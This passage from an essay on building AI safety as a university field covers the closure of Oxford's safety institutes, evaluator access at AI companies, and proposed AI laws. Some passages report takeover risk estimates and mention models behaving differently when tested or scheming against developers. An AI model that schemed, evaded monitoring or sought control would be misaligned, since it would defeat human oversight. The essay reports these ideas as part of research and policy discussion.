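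The staff had complaints of their own. By their count, it took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2020, a donor offered money to hire outside software engineers and expand the institute's COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world. The expansion never happened, because the university would have found it too difficult to accept money for that purpose.

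The freeze began more than two years before the 2023 scandal over Bostrom, so the scandal can't have caused it. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, concluded in August that he was not a racist, and later told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. One commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who was consulted before the scandal for a review of the institute's position at Oxford, recalls that its relationship with the university was "already highly dysfunctional". The scandal may still have mattered, since the institute was looking for allies at the time and its director was not allowed to contact his staff.

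Many of these disputes had a structural cause. The institute outgrew the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior appointment for someone from another discipline. These researchers had no suitable tenure home. The philosophers had little reason to fight for colleagues whose work they could not judge and who, as Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough, valued "cool ideas that could improve the world" over articles in prestigious journals.

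The institute's leaders also chose to keep posts temporary. They offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. Sandberg counts this among the reasons for the institute's success, and he may well be right. Bostrom contrasted his own flexible agenda with the faculty's way of thinking, in which a university whose teacher of ancient philosophy retires after 40 years will "hire another person to teach ancient philosophy". The fourth test is whether a university has this habit of refilling posts. The habit has given ancient philosophy a lasting place at Oxford, but no one ever felt bound to refill a post at the Future of Humanity Institute.

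The institute's senior staff discussed several possible solutions, including handing the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department and leaving the university altogether. None of these plans worked, partly because the staff valued the Oxford name. The institute's largest team had already left in 2021 and become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By contrast, the Center for Data Science at New York University became a department.

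### A quieter closure

The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute and had the same main funder. Open Philanthropy gave £2 million to start it in January 2018, and two private donors promised another £2 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Global Priorities Institute*. Its philosophers and economists published widely in peer-reviewed journals, and Ough calls it "less zany" than the Future of Humanity Institute. In late 2021, more than a year into the freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute reported that it had grown continuously and had 15 full-time researchers. So the faculty was not preventing all its institutes from hiring, and the trouble seems to have been specific to the Future of Humanity Institute.

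The second institute, the Global Priorities Institute, also closed, at the end of July 2025. Its page gives the date but no reason. Open Philanthropy had continued to fund its operations, with one grant of £2,065,000 and later support of £2,395,000. At least part of this money went through a charity outside the university, the Effective Ventures Foundation. The funder may have lost interest, the university may have wanted the institute to end, or its leaders may have decided that it had done its job. The closure suggests that publishing in the right journals and avoiding open conflict with the faculty were not enough to make an institute permanent.

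People and ideas from both institutes outlasted them, as they did at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies. The Global Priorities Institute lists fourteen places that alumni of its economics training programme went on to, at universities such as Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics. Toby Ord, one of the Future of Humanity Institute's senior philosophers, now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, so James Martin's gift still supports the subject at Oxford. Jan Leike, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

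AI safety has failed the fourth test, whether posts are refilled, at these two Oxford institutes, since neither still exists to replace the people who left. Elsewhere it is too early to tell, because most of the computer scientists who have taken up safety in the past few years are decades from retirement. Some may leave much sooner for an AI company, and their departments would then have to decide whether their replacements should also work on safety.

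## Whether the earlier strategies suit AI safety

A biomedical engineering department that took ten years to establish was still useful when it opened, but some people in AI safety doubt that they have that long. AI safety researchers also study models owned by private companies and depend on a few donors, who often know them personally, and no law requires anyone to hire them. These differences make some of the earlier strategies less suitable and others more attractive.

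### How long the field has

Establishing a department has usually taken about a decade or more. San Diego decided to create its cognitive science department nine years after Sloan's first grant for the field. New York University made its data science centre a department about thirteen years after the Moore-Sloan grant began.

Paul Christiano thinks there may be much less time. He used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk for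 the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast the transformation happens. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials.

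Clinical trials can delay a new drug, but nothing similar stops a company from using a new model in its own offices. A takeover of the kind Christiano fears might start there, before most of society had adapted to AI at all. So the disagreement depends largely on whether dangerous AI systems would need slow institutions to cooperate, and also on whether AI can soon do AI research by itself. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first test of this, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

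A donor who can't settle the question can still compare ways of paying for a post. Suppose that every year there is the same chance, *h*, that any later research will come too late to matter. A permanent post is then useful for an average of

1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … = 1 ÷ *h* years.

Christiano's estimate for next year is 10%. If *h* stays at that level in all later years, a permanent post gives 10 useful years on average and a five-year post gives about 4.1. The table shows what the foundation pays per useful year if a post costs an illustrative $250,000 a year.

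| How the foundation pays | *h* = 1% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment of $5.6 million | $56,000 | $560,000 | $1.7 million |
| Five-year grant, after which the post ends | $255,000 | $305,000 | $450,000 |
| Five-year grant, after which the university keeps the post | $12,500 | $125,000 | $375,000 |

Endowing a post is better value than a temporary grant only if *h* is below about 5%. A five-year grant with a university's promise to keep the post is the cheapest option in every column, because the foundation pays nothing for the later years. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for endowed chairs much more than the case for matching grants. But the calculation assumes that the professor starts at once and that the university keeps its promise. Negotiating a match could easily take a year, which is a serious delay if *h* is 30%.

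Short timelines also weaken the case for training new people from scratch. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may finish in 2032. The chance that 2032 is still in time is 59% if *h* is 10% and 17% if *h* is 30%. Henry Manne's summer school took less than four weeks and taught people who already had posts. A similar course could get a professor of computer security working on AI safety within months, and she might continue for another twenty years if there is time.

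Retraining also suits the slower view. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences against AI risks and think people have neglected resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. Much of that work would presumably fall to people in law, public health and computer security, fields that already have university departments.

Christiano also said that AI companies should stop working on better algorithms "right now". If companies or governments slowed AI down, the field would have more time, and doctorates and departments would become better investments. A funder that hopes for a slowdown therefore has some reason to pay for them, even if it currently expects the field to have very little time.

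### Who can study the newest models

Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, according to Transformer. The $710 million that Whitaker spent on biomedical engineering over thirty years would have paid for a few such models at most. Companies also pay researchers far more than universities. David Krueger of the University of Montreal says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

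University researchers can test models that companies have released, and can look inside those whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't see, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which looks for signs that models are working against their developers, wants inside access for itself, but universities would face the same obstacles.

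In autumn 2026 two companies began to let outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would get "employee-like access". OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, which it described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms vary considerably:

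| Assessor and company | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff in the company's offices, using its internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Apollo needs confirmation before publishing what employees say |
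| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into a category it can redact. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in the first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Although METR was allowed to disclose this, readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

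OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fairly concludes that the assessors are good choices but the terms don't meet Altman's commitment.

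The two companies have named seven organisations, none of which is a university. Anthropic is also in early talks with others it has not named, but so far no university group appears to have comparable access.

The terms would be a poor fit for a university. Many universities refuse research contracts that restrict publication, and a junior professor can't put redacted findings in a tenure file. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. Non-profits can accept such conditions more easily, and some have plenty of money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, nearly twice what the Moore and Sloan foundations gave three universities for data science over five years. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect institutions to matter for a long time, have just founded a non-profit to do their research.

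Trying to give universities their own frontier AI laboratories, as Whitaker gave them laboratories for biomedical engineering, therefore looks hopeless. An independent institute like the Hastings Center looks much better suited to AI safety than it was to establishing bioethics in universities. Joint appointments could connect such institutes to universities. A tenured professor could spend a year with METR or Apollo and then return to her department, which would have to agree in advance on how to judge work she couldn't publish.

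Universities can also do useful work without inside access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told a conference that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Academics can develop better methods on models with published weights, although someone inside a company would still have to check that the methods work on its newest models.

### Friends, funders and critics

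Many people in AI safety know one another well, and one funder pays for much of their work. Transformer gives the example of METR, whose founder and several researchers came from frontier AI companies, and which has hired people from Coefficient Giving. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties that close would normally have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic's later promise not to veto METR's findings addresses part of this criticism, but METR's only real power is to publish,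 and the redactions limit what it can publish.

Close ties can also affect what people study and how they interpret it. A paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, is quoted in Transformer. It warns that researchers who already worry about rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, as some researchers did fifty years ago with apes they were trying to teach language. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says one approach to understanding models' inner workings is popular because of the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to that work keep rediscovering existing methods.

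The usual defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to work with people he knows than to vet strangers. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems, since it is unpaid and some overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. Most machine learning researchers, in AI safety or not, now post papers online before peer review.

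The need for speed is a good reason to publish early, but researchers can still submit the work to outsiders afterwards. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding academic venues. They said they were too busy, but they also gave two reasons that have little to do with speed: they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

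Law and economics also began as a small community with wealthy backers, but its members needed jobs in law schools, so they had to persuade colleagues who were not economists. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, by contrast, never persuaded the chemists. AI safety researchers who can get a salary from a sympathetic non-profit have less need to persuade sceptics, so university posts are valuable for the scrutiny they bring as well as for their permanence.

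Tenured professors can also criticise companies more freely than company researchers can. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it would look. The need for independence is therefore a reason to create hard-money posts in ordinary departments and not to rely on a single founding funder, even though Whitaker and Olin achieved a great deal in that role. Tenure does not guarantee independence, however, because a professor may still need computing from a company or want her students to get jobs there.

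Another way to make the field less insular is to define it more broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so that work on bias and privacy would count alongside work on catastrophic risks. They point out that a field's boundaries affect whom officials consult as experts, and they want researchers in both areas to work together more closely.

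A broad definition would bring in many people who already hold university posts, as George Miller's did for cognitive science. It could also have a similar drawback: a department could count a privacy researcher as a replacement for someone who studied the loss of human control. This might satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who think all efforts to reduce harm deserve attention on their merits, but it would probably disappoint a donor mainly concerned about catastrophe.

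### Whether new laws would create jobs

Laws and accreditation rules created a great deal of required work for American bioethics, but far fewer posts. Something similar may soon happen in AI safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

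The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, would rely on independent organisations to check the models. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, and its original version of July 2026 already called for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

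Any of these would create work for people who can test AI systems. But Hashim and colleagues don't mention requiring evaluators to have a particular degree or universities to teach the subject. An evaluator could come straight from an AI company or from a fellowship such as MATS.

The deadlines also favour organisations that already exist. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, and nobody can train an auditor in four weeks. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. That is long enough for a university to teach a one-year master's course, if it has one ready, but not a doctorate.

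The market may also be small. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposed framework, counts roughly five frontier AI companies. If each had four outside teams of six people, they would need

5 × 4 × 6 = 120 people,

which is the size of one summer's MATS cohort. The regulator and the companies would need staff too, so the total could be several times larger. Even so, bioethics had more than a hundred medical schools and thousands of hospitals to serve. The institute also suggests that the government could test so few companies faster and more independently by itself, in which case most of the jobs would be in a federal agency. It adds that a rule requiring tests before release has force only if the agency has enough staff to enforce it.

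European law goes further. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise regulators. Professors are obvious candidates, but they can serve without their universities creating any new posts. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers and has tested models largely with the companies' cooperation rather than under a licensing law. Such an institute competes with universities for staff but also gives their graduates jobs.

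*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they manage risks. A company can assign this work to its existing staff, much as hospitals formed ethics committees from their own doctors and nurses.

Closeness to policy therefore looks useful for influencing companies but a weak way to create university posts, at least under the rules now on offer. A requirement to teach safety in every computer science degree would probably create more posts. Departments might meet it with a few lectures by existing professors, as many medical schools did with ethics, but computer science has so many students that even a short course would need many teachers.

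Governments could also pay for evaluation directly. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Universities might be able to compete for such funding if they could accept the restrictions on publishing. But given what happened to the grants for area studies, they would be wise not to promise permanent posts based on it.
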